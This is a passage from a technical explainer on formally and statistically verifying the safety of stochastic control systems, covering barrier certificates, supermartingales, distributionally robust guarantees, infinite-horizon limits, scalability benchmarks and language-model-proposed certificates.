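For the cart with normal pushes, this method would find no invariant region. Repeating a push of size w takes the cart toward 2w, so no region on the track can be invariant once the log contains a push above one meter. A log of 100 pushes has a 99% chance of containing such a push. The method has the same weakness as using the largest recorded push, since both treat a rare disturbance as one that could occur at every step.

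### Estimating the average in a supermartingale condition

A supermartingale condition limits an average, so a rare disturbance counts only in proportion to its probability. We can estimate the average from the log and add a margin for sampling error. For the cart with B(x) = x²/4, if pushes average zero,

$$\mathbb{E}[B(x_{t+1})] = \frac{B(x_t)}{4} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}{4}$$

so the log only has to supply an upper bound on E[w²]. Suppose we know that no push can exceed 2.5 meters, so that w² lies between 0 and 6.25. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true average exceeds the sample average by more than

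$$6.25\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

with probability at most δ. For 4,603 pushes and δ = 1% the margin is 0.14. If the sample average is 0.25, we use 0.39, and the bound on failure within ten steps rises from 0.48 to 0.64. Neither figure is useful, but most of the excess comes from the choice of B rather than from the missing distribution.

In this calculation, B is fixed before the data are examined. If an optimizer chooses B using the same log, it tends to pick a function whose sample average happens to fall below its expectation, and Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed function no longer applies. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) replaces the expectation with a sample average and a margin from Chebyshev's inequality. According to Wu and colleagues, this step needs further justification because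 B is chosen using the same data.

Their own version uses a margin τ that covers all functions in the family at once. It requires

$$M \ge \frac{U^2}{\tau^2}\Big(2R + \sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\Big)^2$$

samples, where U limits the size of the coefficients and R the size of the terms they multiply. On the first test system, U = 8, τ = 0.01 and δ = 0.001. Even with R = 1, that is about 21 million samples. The results were then only about 0.01 worse than with the true distribution, which is the margin itself. A simulator can supply that many samples, but a machine's log rarely can. A cheaper option is to choose B on one half of the log and estimate its average on the other.

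Even then, the average depends on the current state, and the theorem gives confidence 1 − δ for each state separately. The estimate may be wrong at different states for different logs, and nobody knows in advance which states a run will visit. The researchers therefore claim only one-step safety here. They note that the problem disappears when both the system and the certificate are piecewise linear, because the sampling error then involves only the average of w and is the same at every state. Mathiesen, Romao and colleagues (2024) approximate nonlinear systems in this way in *A data-driven approach for safety quantification of non-linear stochastic systems*.

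### When f is unknown too

In *Data-Driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021), Salamati and colleagues verified that an unknown heating system keeps a room comfortable for a finite time. Such methods usually need Lipschitz constants to cover states between the sampled ones. In *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025), Wu, Wagner and colleagues give a weaker guarantee that doesn't require these constants. With confidence 1 − δ, for at least a fraction 1 − α₁ of the states in the safe set, the next state is safe with probability at least 1 − α₂.

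The verifier draws states uniformly from the safe set and observes one transition from each, without needing to measure w. The sample first bounds the overall probability of a violation, over random states and disturbances, by α₁α₂. If more than a fraction α₁ of states had a violation probability above α₂, the overall probability would be higher than that. The number of transitions required is

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\alpha_1\alpha_2}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + m + 1\Big)$$

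which is 15,053 for a two-variable system with α₁ = α₂ = 0.05, δ = 10⁻⁶ and four coefficients.

The certificate adds nothing to this claim. The researchers define h as −1 outside the safe set and as a nonnegative polynomial inside it. An unsafe next state violates the condition whatever the polynomial is, and if every sampled next state is safe, the zero polynomial satisfies it. The test therefore passes exactly when all sampled next states are safe, so counting the safe ones would be enough. Counting requires 5,520 transitions to satisfy (1 − 0.0025)^N ≤ 10⁻⁶.

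This test passed on five of nine benchmark systems, as did a variant that observes 45 transitions from each sampled state. A third method, which uses averages, gives a different bound for each state and produced bounds on all nine systems. On a predator–prey model, it certified a 30% probability of a safe next step from a state near the boundary, where the true probability was 44%. From a state near the center, it certified 97%, and the true probability was essentially 100%.

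The researchers also tested a learned driving policy in the simulator CARLA. The policy must keep its car 5 to 15 meters behind a leading car and within 20 km/h of that car's speed, which varies randomly between 45 and 75 km/h. The one-transition test failed even when α₁ and α₂ were both 0.5. The method based on averages gave one-step bounds that average about 84% and are valid for at least 95% of states.

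### Why one safe step doesn't make a safe run

Suppose a software fault throws the cart off the track whenever it is within two centimeters of the middle. These positions make up 1% of the track. From every other position, the next step is safe with probability at least 97%, so the claim with α₁ = α₂ = 0.05 is true. But the policy steers toward the middle. The cart is in the faulty zone at about 2.8% of steps, and more than nine in ten runs of 100 steps end in failure. (A test on 15,053 transitions would catch this fault, but the statement it certifies doesn't rule it out.)

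Wu and colleagues propose reapplying their guarantee at each step while the system runs. They argue that the fraction of safe states stays valid wherever the system goes because it measures the safe set. The fraction does stay valid, but a run doesn't visit states uniformly and can spend most of its time in the 5% of states that the guarantee doesn't cover. The theorem also holds for other distributions of states, provided the samples come from them. A verifier could sample the states that the policy visits, but anyone who can do that can usually record and test whole runs.

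The (1 − ε)^k guarantee extends over several steps because, from every state in the certified region, the next state is also in the region with probability at least 1 − ε. The same bound therefore applies at the next step.

### Every distribution near the data

A distributionally robust guarantee must hold for every distribution within a stated distance r of an estimate. The usual measure is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which we must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For pushes it is in meters. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications*, let an adversary choose a distribution Q within this distance at each step. For a fixed policy, the safety recursion becomes

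$$V_k(x) = \mathbf{1}_S(x)\inf_{Q:\,d(Q,\hat P)\le r}\ \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\big[V_{k+1}(f(x,\pi(x),w))\big]$$

where P̂ is the estimate, for instance equal weight on each recorded disturbance. Searching over all distributions looks impossible, but duality reduces the problem to choosing one number λ ≥ 0, a price per meter for moving probability. If v(w) is the value of V_{k+1} after disturbance w, the infimum equals

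$$\sup_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{-\lambda r + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\inf_{w}\big[v(w)+\lambda\,|w-w_i|\big]\Big\}$$

Each recorded disturbance w_i is moved to the value that does the most damage relative to the penalty for moving it. Chen and colleagues also define barrier certificates whose condition holds for every distribution in the set.

When failures are rare, even a small r can greatly increase their worst-case probability. With r = 1 centimeter, the adversary can move every push between 0.96 and 1.5 meters to just past 1.5, which takes the cart off the right end from x = 1. This raises the probability of that failure from 0.135% to 2.8%. A smaller r would be hard to justify with 4,603 recorded pushes, because their empirical distribution is typically about a centimeter from the true one. *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (2026) uses bounds on this kind of distance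 to set the radius for uncertainty about the environment.

*Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares the share of samples that fail with a threshold adjusted for the Wasserstein distance. The system normally follows a high-performance policy and can switch to a certified backup, so the method searches only over when to switch. The paper applies the method to a simple vehicle model, a racing car and a fighter jet. If f is unknown, the nearby distributions can be transition kernels instead. *Data-Driven Safety Verification using Barrier Certificates and Matrix Zonotopes* (2025) describes this approach in its review of earlier work.

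### Independent samples from the right conditions

The strongest objection to all these methods is that logged disturbances are rarely independent draws from the conditions in which the machine will operate. If each gust has a correlation of 0.8 with the one before, as in the earlier wind example, 4,603 consecutive readings estimate the average push only as precisely as 511 independent ones. A verifier who treats all 4,603 as independent will report far too much confidence. An error in f causes a similar problem, because the calculated pushes then include the model's error, which may depend on the state.

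One remedy is to use only widely spaced readings. Keeping every twentieth gust reduces the correlation between successive samples to about 1%, but leaves just 230 gusts. If the form of the dependence is known, the verifier can instead add the wind's memory to the state, as before, and calculate the independent noise e_t from the log. Treating whole runs as samples avoids such a model, as long as the runs are independent of each other, for example because they took place on different days.

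The methods above can fail if the log comes from summer and the machine will run in winter. A distributionally robust guarantee covers this change if the winter distribution is within r of the estimate, but r must then be large. For example, if the standard deviation of the pushes rises from 0.5 to 0.6 meters, the two distributions are 8 centimeters apart. From x = 1, the probability of running off the right end then rises to 0.6%, but a guarantee with r = 8 centimeters has to allow for 12%. Since the log contains no winter data, r has to be chosen using some other knowledge of the wind.

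## Can safety be guaranteed with no time limit?

A safety guarantee with no time limit would be useful for a machine that runs for years, but whether one can exist depends mainly on how large the disturbances can get. If no push exceeds 0.5 meters, the cart stays on its track forever. But if the pushes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 meters, the cart is certain to leave the track eventually under any policy.

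### Why unbounded pushes make failure certain

Suppose that from every safe state, the next state is unsafe with probability at least q > 0. A system that is still safe at step t is then safe at step t + 1 with probability at most 1 − q, whatever happened before. Multiplying over T steps gives

$$\Pr(\text{safe for } T \text{ steps}) \le (1-q)^T$$

which tends to zero as T grows. If τ is the first unsafe step, its expected value is also bounded:

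$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] = \sum_{T \ge 0} \Pr(\tau > T) \le \sum_{T \ge 0} (1-q)^T = \frac{1}{q}$$

Even if the controller always takes the safest action, which brings the cart exactly to the middle, a push of more than two meters still causes a failure. The probability of such a push at each step, q, is about 0.000063, so the expected time to failure is at most about 16,000 steps. Under the policy π(x) = −0.5x, it is only about 1,950 steps, because the cart is usually off-center when the push comes. A stronger motor or a better-trained network could raise that figure toward 16,000, but not above it.

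The argument requires a single q that works at every safe state. If the chance of failure shrinks fast enough along a run, the system may survive forever with positive probability.

### What lasting safety requires

In their paper on infinite-time safety, Wu and colleagues show that the system has a positive chance of staying safe forever from some starting state if and only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set. They assume that f is continuous, that the safe set is compact, and that the disturbances are independent draws from a compact set W, with positive probability near every point of W.

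If the safe set contains a robust invariant set, a system that starts in the invariant set never leaves it and so stays safe forever. Conversely, let V(x) be the probability of staying safe forever from x. Continuity and compactness ensure that V has a highest value M. Suppose M is positive. At a state where V equals M, the average of V over the possible next states is also M. No next state can have a value above M, so the next state has value M with probability 1. Because the states with value M form a closed set and every open subset of W has positive probability, the next state has value M for every w in W. The states with value M therefore form a robust invariant set.

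M is therefore 1 whenever it is positive, so either some start is perfectly safe or failure is certain from every start. An invariant set fits on the cart's track only if no push exceeds one meter, which is half the distance from the middle to either end. In the earlier example, the pushes are uniform and can reach 1.05 meters, so the cart is certain to fail, although this takes about seven million steps on average.

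Wu and colleagues build their method on this result. They first compute a robust invariant set from f and W, which requires no probabilities. They then use recorded disturbances to bound the chance of reaching that set safely within a fixed number of steps. Once the system is inside, no disturbance in W can make it fail. The recorded data support the guarantee only until the system enters the set, after which the guarantee depends on W containing every disturbance that occurs.

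Similar results exist for models written as transition kernels. According to *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014), a process can stay in a set forever with positive probability only if the set contains an "attractor". *Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes* (Tkachev and Abate, 2012) connects such sets to a difficulty in computing infinite-horizon probabilities, which is that the equations for them can have more than one solution. The probability F of ever failing satisfies F = 1 on the unsafe set and F(x) = E[F(next state)] elsewhere. If the cart's pushes never exceed 0.5 meters, the true F is zero on the interval [−1, 1], but the function that equals 1 everywhere satisfies the same equations. Running a finite abstraction for longer doesn't help either, because its error bound grows with the horizon.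 With 77,000 cells, the cart's error bound grows by 0.1 percentage points every ten steps and reaches 100 points after 10,000 steps.

Unbounded noise can coexist with lasting safety if it vanishes somewhere. Suppose the pushes are proportional to the cart's distance from the middle, so that

$$x_{t+1} = (0.5 + v_t)\,x_t$$

with v_t normal and standard deviation 0.5. At x = 0 there is no push at all, so that single point is a robust invariant set. The function B(x) = x⁴/16 is at least 1 off the track, and its average next value is 0.625 B(x). The supermartingale inequality then bounds the probability of *ever* failing by B(x_0), which is 6.25% from one meter away and 0.4% from half a meter. This certificate depends entirely on the noise disappearing at the middle. Adding even a small normal push of fixed size would make failure certain again.

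A model can also contain absorbing states, which the system never leaves. In the running example of *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026), a random walk freezes once its position is no longer between 0 and 100. An absorbing state is a reasonable model of a vehicle that parks and switches off, but a poor model of a drone that has to keep hovering at its destination.

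### Guarantees that end on arrival

A reach-avoid property has no deadline, but its requirement ends when the system reaches the target, so it can hold even if the system is certain to fail later. From x_0 = 1, the cart with normal pushes gets within 0.6 meters of the middle without first leaving the track in more than 99% of runs. In every one of those runs, the cart would leave the track if the run continued long enough.

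Some certificates nevertheless require more than the reach-avoid property itself. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares five sets of conditions. The most restrictive combines a ranking supermartingale with a barrier function proving that the system stays safe forever with probability at least p. For the cart with normally distributed pushes, no such barrier function exists for any p above zero.

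Žikelić and colleagues require their certificate to decrease only until arrival, which avoids this problem. But they also assume a compact state space that the system never leaves, and normally distributed pushes eventually take the cart out of any bounded region. Cao and colleagues point out that this can be repaired by also requiring the certificate to be at least 1/(1 − p) everywhere outside that region.

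Other conditions come from Xue (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification*. For safety with no time limit, Xue proves that the usual supermartingale conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. For reach-avoid, Xue uses a function v that can't exceed the probability of success:

- v(x_0) ≥ p at the starting state.
- v ≤ 1 on the target and v ≤ 0 on the unsafe set.
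- v(x) ≤ E[v(f(x, π(x), w))] at safe states outside the target.

These conditions alone are not enough, because a cart that never moves can satisfy them all with v = 1 at every safe state, yet never reach the target. Xue therefore assumes that the system has zero probability of staying forever among the safe states outside the target. Under this assumption, the conditions are necessary and sufficient when v is bounded on the safe set. Normally distributed noise on a bounded safe set guarantees the assumption, though it also rules out lasting safety.

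Without the assumption, Xue multiplies the expectation by a discount γ below 1. The motionless cart now fails the test, because v = 1 is greater than γ. Discounting makes late arrivals count for less, so it slightly understates the probability of success. For the cart, which takes about two steps to arrive, γ = 0.999 lowers the result by only about 0.2 percentage points. Any p strictly below the true probability from a given start can be proved as a lower bound with some choice of γ and v.

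With infinitely many initial states, a single γ may not be close enough to 1 for all of them. Later work resolved this for compact initial sets, and *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* goes further, showing that a polynomial certificate exists. This result requires the true probability to exceed p at every initial state, and the system must be uniformly unlikely to land in any region of tiny volume. The paper also assumes that one step from the safe set can't leave some bounded region. The result therefore doesn't cover the cart with normally distributed pushes, but it would if the tails were cut off at, say, ten meters.

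The table summarizes the five sets of conditions in the comparison, along with Xue's undiscounted one.

| Conditions | Main assumption or requirement | Usable for the cart with normal pushes? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety barrier and ranking supermartingale | Positive chance of staying safe forever | No |
| Reach-avoid supermartingale, decreasing by a fixed amount | Enclosing robust invariant set | Only with the repair |
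| Reach-avoid supermartingale, decreasing by a fixed factor | Enclosing robust invariant set | Only with the repair |
| Xue's undiscounted condition | No run stays between safe set and target forever | Yes |
| Xue's discounted condition | v bounded on the safe set | Yes |
| Two functions, with v bounding the average rise of the second | Second function bounded | Yes |

The last condition also prevents lingering, by requiring the second function to rise on average by at least v at each step outside the target. A bounded function can't rise indefinitely, so v can't stay positive if the system stays outside the target forever.

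Cao and colleagues' experiments mostly agree with the theory. On a polynomial system with two state variables, they proved a success probability of 65% with the discounted condition but could not prove even 15% with the most restrictive conditions. On a linear system, they trained small neural networks as certificates for p = 80%. With four neurons in each hidden layer, the discounted and two-function conditions succeeded and both reach-avoid supermartingales failed. With eight neurons, the supermartingales succeeded too, so the earlier failures came from the search rather than the conditions. They stopped each search after ten rounds, so a failure is weak evidence that no certificate exists.

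### The continuous-time guarantee that failed

For a time, one class of barrier functions seemed to provide lasting safety under unbounded noise. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) claimed that two kinds of barrier function keep a system safe with probability 1. The paper models motion in continuous time with a stochastic differential equation, in which the noise is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk.

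*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) disproves the claim for one of the two kinds, zero barrier functions. A zero barrier function h is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, and its average rate of change must be at least −h. Without noise, this condition guarantees safety because h can shrink no faster than exponentially and so never becomes negative. With noise, the condition limits only the average rate of change, so h can still become negative.

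One counterexample is uncontrolled Brownian motion, where the safe set is x ≥ 0 and h(x) = x. The average rate of change of h is zero, which is at least −x in the safe set, so the condition holds. But Brownian motion that starts at 1 has a 32% chance of going below zero within one unit of time, and it is certain to do so eventually.

The faulty step is an induction. The original proof fixes a level θ and considers the successive times at which h passes above and below it. It proves an inequality on each interval between these times and concludes that the inequality always holds, which requires the intervals to cover all of time. But when Brownian motion reaches a level, it then crosses that level infinitely often within any length of time, however short. All the crossing times therefore coincide, and the induction never reaches any time after the first crossing. Discrete-time proofs don't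 have this problem, because an induction over steps 0, 1, 2, … reaches every step.

The guarantee does survive for reciprocal barrier functions, which become infinite at the boundary. The original proof used the same induction for these, and So and colleagues could neither repair it nor find a counterexample, so they gave a different proof. They also derive a corrected condition for h. If m is the average rate of change of h and s measures the strength of its noise, the condition is

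$$m - \frac{s^2}{h} \ge -h^2\,\alpha(h)$$

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. As h approaches zero, the term s²/h grows without limit unless the noise fades, so the controller must push back ever harder. Even an unlimited push can be too weak. With constant noise, a push that grows like h^(−1/2) still lets the system reach the boundary with positive probability.

*Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) notes that control inputs need to be unbounded at the boundary, which no real motor can supply. A digital controller also acts only once per step, and a normal push can carry the cart past the boundary before the next action. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (Nishimura and Hoshino, 2022) proposes a version of the zero barrier function that gives a probability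 of staying safe instead of certainty.

### Forever, for one mission, or per hour

A verifier who can't rule out large disturbances has to give up either certainty or the unlimited time horizon. Xue's paper prioritizes infinite-time guarantees because some missions have no predictable end, but concludes that finite-time verification is more practical for systems with Gaussian noise. *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2024) provides upper and lower bounds for the finite-time case.

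A mission probability depends heavily on the length of the mission. When it starts from the middle, the cart with normal pushes fails in 0.44% of ten-step runs, about 5% of 100-step runs and about 40% of 1,000-step runs. A single failure rate can summarize these results because, after the first few steps, a cart that is still on the track fails at a nearly constant rate of about 0.05% per step. If each step lasts one second and someone puts the cart back after each failure, that is about 1.8 failures per hour.

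The finite-horizon certificates from earlier also bound this rate. They guarantee survival for N steps with probability at least (1 − B(x_0))(1 − β)^N, so the long-run failure rate per step is at most β. Summing this probability bound over N gives an expected time to failure of at least (1 − B(x_0))/β. The best function found for the cart had β = 0.0043, which gives a lower bound of about 230 steps. The true value is about 1,950 steps, between this bound and the upper limit of 16,000.

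The kind of claim we can justify depends on the tail of the disturbance distribution, meaning how often very large pushes occur. The next table compares three distributions, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 meters. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak than the normal distribution and produces extreme values more often.

| Distribution | Largest possible push | Chance of a push above 2 m | Expected steps to failure |
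|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.87 m | 0 | Never fails under π |
| Normal | No limit | 0.0063% | At most 16,000 |
| Laplace | No limit | 0.35% | At most 290 |

We could usually tell these three apart from a log of 4,603 pushes. About 210 of the normal pushes would exceed one meter and none of the uniform ones would, while about 16 of the Laplace pushes would exceed two meters. But no log can establish a limit on the size of the pushes. Even if none of the 4,603 exceeded one meter, the 99% confidence bound on how often such pushes occur would still be an average of ten in 10,000 steps.

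A larger safety margin makes it harder to tell from data whether an invariant set exists. On a track that extends five meters each way, only pushes above 2.5 meters rule one out. Normally distributed pushes exceed that about once in 1.7 million steps, so even a long log would probably look the same whether or not such pushes are possible.

A claim of safety with no time limit needs a physical reason why disturbances can't exceed a certain size. A motor that clips its commands limits the errors in those commands, but not the force of a shove from a passerby. Without a physical limit, a long record of large disturbances can still support an estimate of the probability of failure during a mission, or of the failure rate per hour. The mission probability suits a machine that someone inspects and restarts after every job, while the hourly rate is more useful for one that runs continuously, provided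 the record covers storms as well as calm days.

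## How much certainty is given up to handle larger systems?

The cart has one state variable and the walking robot has 18. Almost everything we calculated for the cart takes more computation with each added variable, and most of it becomes infeasible long before 18. With a large system, a verifier can either prove something about a smaller model or test the full simulator and make only a statistical claim.

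### Why proofs become expensive

A grid with 100 cells per axis has 10,000 cells in two dimensions and 10¹² in six. Storing one eight-byte number per cell of the six-dimensional grid takes 8 terabytes. At the same resolution, a grid for the walking robot would have 10³⁶ cells.

Disturbances add to the computation if the verifier also divides W into cells to bound an average over w. With six disturbance variables and 100 pieces per axis, each average has 10¹² terms, and every cell of the state space needs its own average. (Independent noise in each coordinate avoids this, as we saw.) *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example, a patrol robot with two state variables. Adding one bounded disturbance, divided into steps of 0.1, raised the computing time from 2.5 to 14.6 seconds and lowered the probability of reaching the target safely from 81%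 to 64%.

A verifier that computes a network's Lipschitz constant by multiplying one bound per layer also multiplies the errors in those bounds. If each of four layers has a bound twice as high as necessary, the product is 16 times too high, and the grid has to be 16 times finer along every axis. That means 256 times as many points in two dimensions and about 17 million times as many in six.

More computing power can't solve every case. Worst-case safety is undecidable for general nonlinear systems, and even checking a neural network on its own is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time on the hardest networks. Verification programs can therefore return "unknown" as well as "safe" or "unsafe".

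### What sampling costs

The number of test runs needed doesn't depend on the number of state variables, although each run takes longer on a larger system. Showing with 99% confidence that the failure rate is at most ε takes about 4.6/ε runs, none of which may fail. For ε = one in a million, that is about 4.6 million runs. A grid with 100 cells per axis has 1 million cells in three dimensions and 100 million in four. Making ε a hundred times smaller multiplies the number of runs by 100, and adding an axis multiplies the number of cells by the same factor. The comparison is rough because simulating a run and processing a cell take different amounts of time, but it suggests that sampling takes less computation than a grid for systems with more than a handful of variables, unless ε is extremely small.

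In a model of a sewage plant that may overflow in heavy rain, the computing time depends on how rare an overflow is. Abate and colleagues reprint the times below, which are from 2021. Each estimate has a 95% confidence interval of about ±10%.

| Estimated probability of the rare event | Ordinary sampling | Numerical integration |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 in 1,000 | 1 s | 0.14 s |
| 1.5 in 10,000 | 6 s | 0.13 s |
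| 1.3 in 100,000 | 67 s | 0.13 s |
| 0.9 in a million | 865 s | 0.11 s |

The integration takes the same time however rare the event is, but it's this fast only because the model has a single random variable.

### What the competing programs proved

Research teams test both approaches in ARCH-COMP, an annual competition in which they run their verification programs on shared benchmarks. The organizers call it "friendly" and don't rank the programs. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results for neural-network controllers. The latest results for stochastic models are from 2025, since EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026) lists no report in that category.

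Four programs took part in the neural-network category, which had 12 benchmarks. Together they settled ten, if we count an aircraft collision-avoidance problem that the teams simplified by fixing how the pilot responds. Some of the answers were refutations, as when three programs found runs in which an airplane model with 12 variables breaks its requirement.

The largest system with a proof was a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a controller with three layers of 64 neurons. The quadrotor must be at a height of about one meter at the end of five seconds. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes, after dividing the initial set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only with an initial set a hundred times smaller in each of six dimensions, which leaves a trillionth of the volume. These proofs are for continuous time. No program produced a proof for the quadrotor in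 the discrete-time tests of Akinwande and colleagues, so success on one version doesn't guarantee success on the other.

Systems with few variables can also be hard to verify. A spacecraft-docking problem has four, and no program has solved it. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its nonlinear safety requirement, a speed limit that rises with the distance to the other craft. Both the speed and the distance are square roots of sums of squares of the state variables. CartPole also has four variables, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so the bounds can grow at each of 500 steps. CORA verified it only for an initial set with sides 40% of the original length, or about 2.6% of the volume.

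All the controllers had fewer than a thousand neurons, and the programs settled essentially the same cases as the year before. Almost the only disturbance was again the tiny one in the car problem. JuliaReach holds it constant throughout each run, so its proof doesn't cover disturbances that change from step to step.

In the stochastic category, one problem models a building's temperature with seven state variables. A controller must keep one room within half a degree of 20 degrees Celsius for six steps. The program IntervalMDP.jl divided the seven-dimensional space into 4.9 million cells and ran for over two hours. Its guaranteed probability of success was below one in ten billion from every cell, with an upper bound near 100%, so the result is almost uninformative. SySCoRe first replaced the model with a two-variable one, bounding the error this introduces, and then used 9 million cells.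 In 71 seconds, it guaranteed a 97.3% probability of success from the best starting states.

The two grids have a similar total number of cells, but IntervalMDP.jl's seven-axis grid has only 8 to 15 cells per axis, while a two-axis grid of that size has about 3,000. The teams disagreed about the building's exact equations, so the programs may have solved slightly different problems. IntervalMDP.jl also ran for 31 hours on a seven-variable vehicle, and its guaranteed lower bound on the probability of success was zero because none of its cells was small enough to fit inside the target.

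The next table puts these results beside others from 2025 and 2026. The times come from different computers, and some of them include training.

| Method | System | State variables | Policy | Horizon | Guarantee | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable sets (CORA) | Quadrotor | 12 | Network, 192 neurons | 50 control steps | Every start, no disturbance | 33 s |
| Reachable sets (four programs) | Spacecraft docking | 4 | Network, 512 neurons | 40 control steps | None | – |
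| Monotone barrier function | Road traffic | 1,000 | None | Unlimited | Every start and every inflow | 9 min |
| Polynomial certificate (PRoTECT) | Patient under anesthesia | 3 | None | 10 s | Safe with probability 95% | 2 s |
| Interval grid (IntervalMDP.jl) | Building | 7 | Chosen by the program | 6 steps | Practically zero | 2.2 h |
| Reduced model and grid (SySCoRe) | Building | 7, reduced to 2 | Chosen by the program | 6 steps | Up to 97.3% | 71 s |
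| Sampling (*SMC-ES*) | Walker2D | 18 | Trained network | 1,000 steps | At most 1% of runs fail, with 99% confidence, averaged over starts | 8.1 h on up to 1,000 processors |

The table leaves out neural supermartingales because the main results on them are older. The logarithmic version reached four state variables in a preliminary test in 2024. The traffic result is the only proof in the table for hundreds of variables, and it depends on a special property of the system. For a trained policy with more than 12 variables, the table has only a statistical claim.

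### Making a large proof smaller

Special structure such as monotonicity can remove the exponential growth completely, though few robots are monotone. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* compares its method with two general-purpose ones on a model of interacting animal populations. With two populations, the general methods took 48 and 86 seconds. With three, neither finished within 12 hours. The monotone method took about 5 seconds for two populations and 10 for a hundred, and it evaluated f seven more times than there were populations.

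A compositional proof instead divides a system into parts and proves each one safe under assumptions about the others. Suppose a hundred carts stand in a ring, and each is affected by the cart before it:

$$x_i' = 0.5\,x_i + 0.1\,x_{i-1} + w_i, \qquad |w_i| \le 0.4$$

If every cart is within a meter of its own middle, each will be at most 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1 meter from it at the next step. By induction, all hundred carts stay within a meter forever, so no calculation in a hundred dimensions is needed.

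A proof that treats the neighboring cart as an adversary can be too pessimistic. Take two carts without disturbances that follow x′ = 0.5x + 0.6y and y′ = 0.5y − 0.6x. Their combined distance, √(x² + y²), shrinks by 22% at every step. A proof that uses only the bounds |x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 1 has to allow for |x′| = 1.1, so it can't show that x stays within its bound. The bounds on failure probability also add up across the parts. If each of a hundred independent carts fails in 0.44% of ten-step runs, adding the bounds gives 44% for at least one failure, while the true figure is 36%. Each part of a large system must therefore be far more reliable than the whole needs to be.

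Training can also make a policy easier to verify. One ARCH-COMP benchmark has two controllers for the same robot, which must drive around an obstacle to a goal. One controller was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other was trained using whole sets of possible states instead of single points. CORA proved the ordinary controller correct in 412 seconds and the set-trained one in 2.3 seconds. Someone who has to verify a finished policy doesn't have this option.

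### Certificates proposed by a language model

Finding a certificate is often harder than checking one, so a language model can propose candidates that are then checked. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, October 2026) presents a system in which a language model proposes a formula for the certificate and, where needed, one for the policy. The system turns each condition the certificate must satisfy into a separate mathematical statement and first tests these statements at sampled states. Those that pass go to an SMT solver, a program that searches for a counterexample or proves that none exists. If the solver can't decide, or the statement doesn't suit it, a language model writes a proof in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. Counterexamples and failed proofs go back to the model, which can propose up to five certificates.

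One example shows why both checkers are useful. A system with two state variables starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disk of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model proposed the function 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is positive inside the unit circle, and positive values mark the safe side. The solvers confirmed three of the four conditions but ran out of time on the last, which contains a cosine. It requires the function to increase along trajectories everywhere on the circle, so that none can cross outward. The Lean proof, accepted on the third attempt, splits the rate of increase into parts. Two of them add up to at least 1, another is at least −0.7 and the cosine term is never negative, so the rate is at least 0.3.

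The researchers tested the system on 105 problems about stability and safety, with these results:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| First proposal only, no feedback | 63 |
| SMT solvers only | 57 |
| Lean only | 60 |
| Complete system | 81 |

The solvers and Lean succeed on different problems. Of the 81 certificates that the complete system verified, the solvers alone could check all 41 that involve only polynomials, averaging under two seconds each. Of the other 40, the solvers checked 18 and Lean checked 34. Lean took around ten minutes when it succeeded.

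The benchmark includes 25 problems with five or more state variables, but its systems have no disturbance w, and its policies are short formulas rather than trained networks. A supermartingale certificate would also require proofs about averages. The results are good evidence that language models can find certificates, but they are not yet evidence about whether anyone can certify a policy like the walking robot's.

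### Can the checker be wrong?

Cao and colleagues also rechecked certificates from five older methods against the exact conditions. Under their own rules, the methods had verified 19 of the 51 problems they could be applied to, but only 11 of those 19 passed the recheck.

In four of the failures, a solver had returned "δ-sat", meaning that a slightly loosened version of the search for a counterexample has a solution, so a real counterexample may or may not exist. Some methods accept the certificate anyway. Others leave out a small region around the origin or replace a cosine with a polynomial approximation, so they prove the result for a slightly different problem. A certificate that fails a strict check may still be correct, but it is unproven.

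Rounding is another source of error. Computers usually store about 16 significant digits, so a program may store a push limit of 1 + 10⁻¹⁶ meters as exactly 1. It would then wrongly classify the cart's whole track as a robust invariant set. That error is harmless because the limit is off by less than the width of an atom, but other rounding errors may matter. In the earlier example of a value function used as a certificate, the function can reach 100, but its guaranteed decrease was only 0.00007 per step. In the single-precision format common in neural-network software, neighboring numbers near 100 are about 0.000008 apart, so about twenty rounding errors in the same direction could use up the whole margin.

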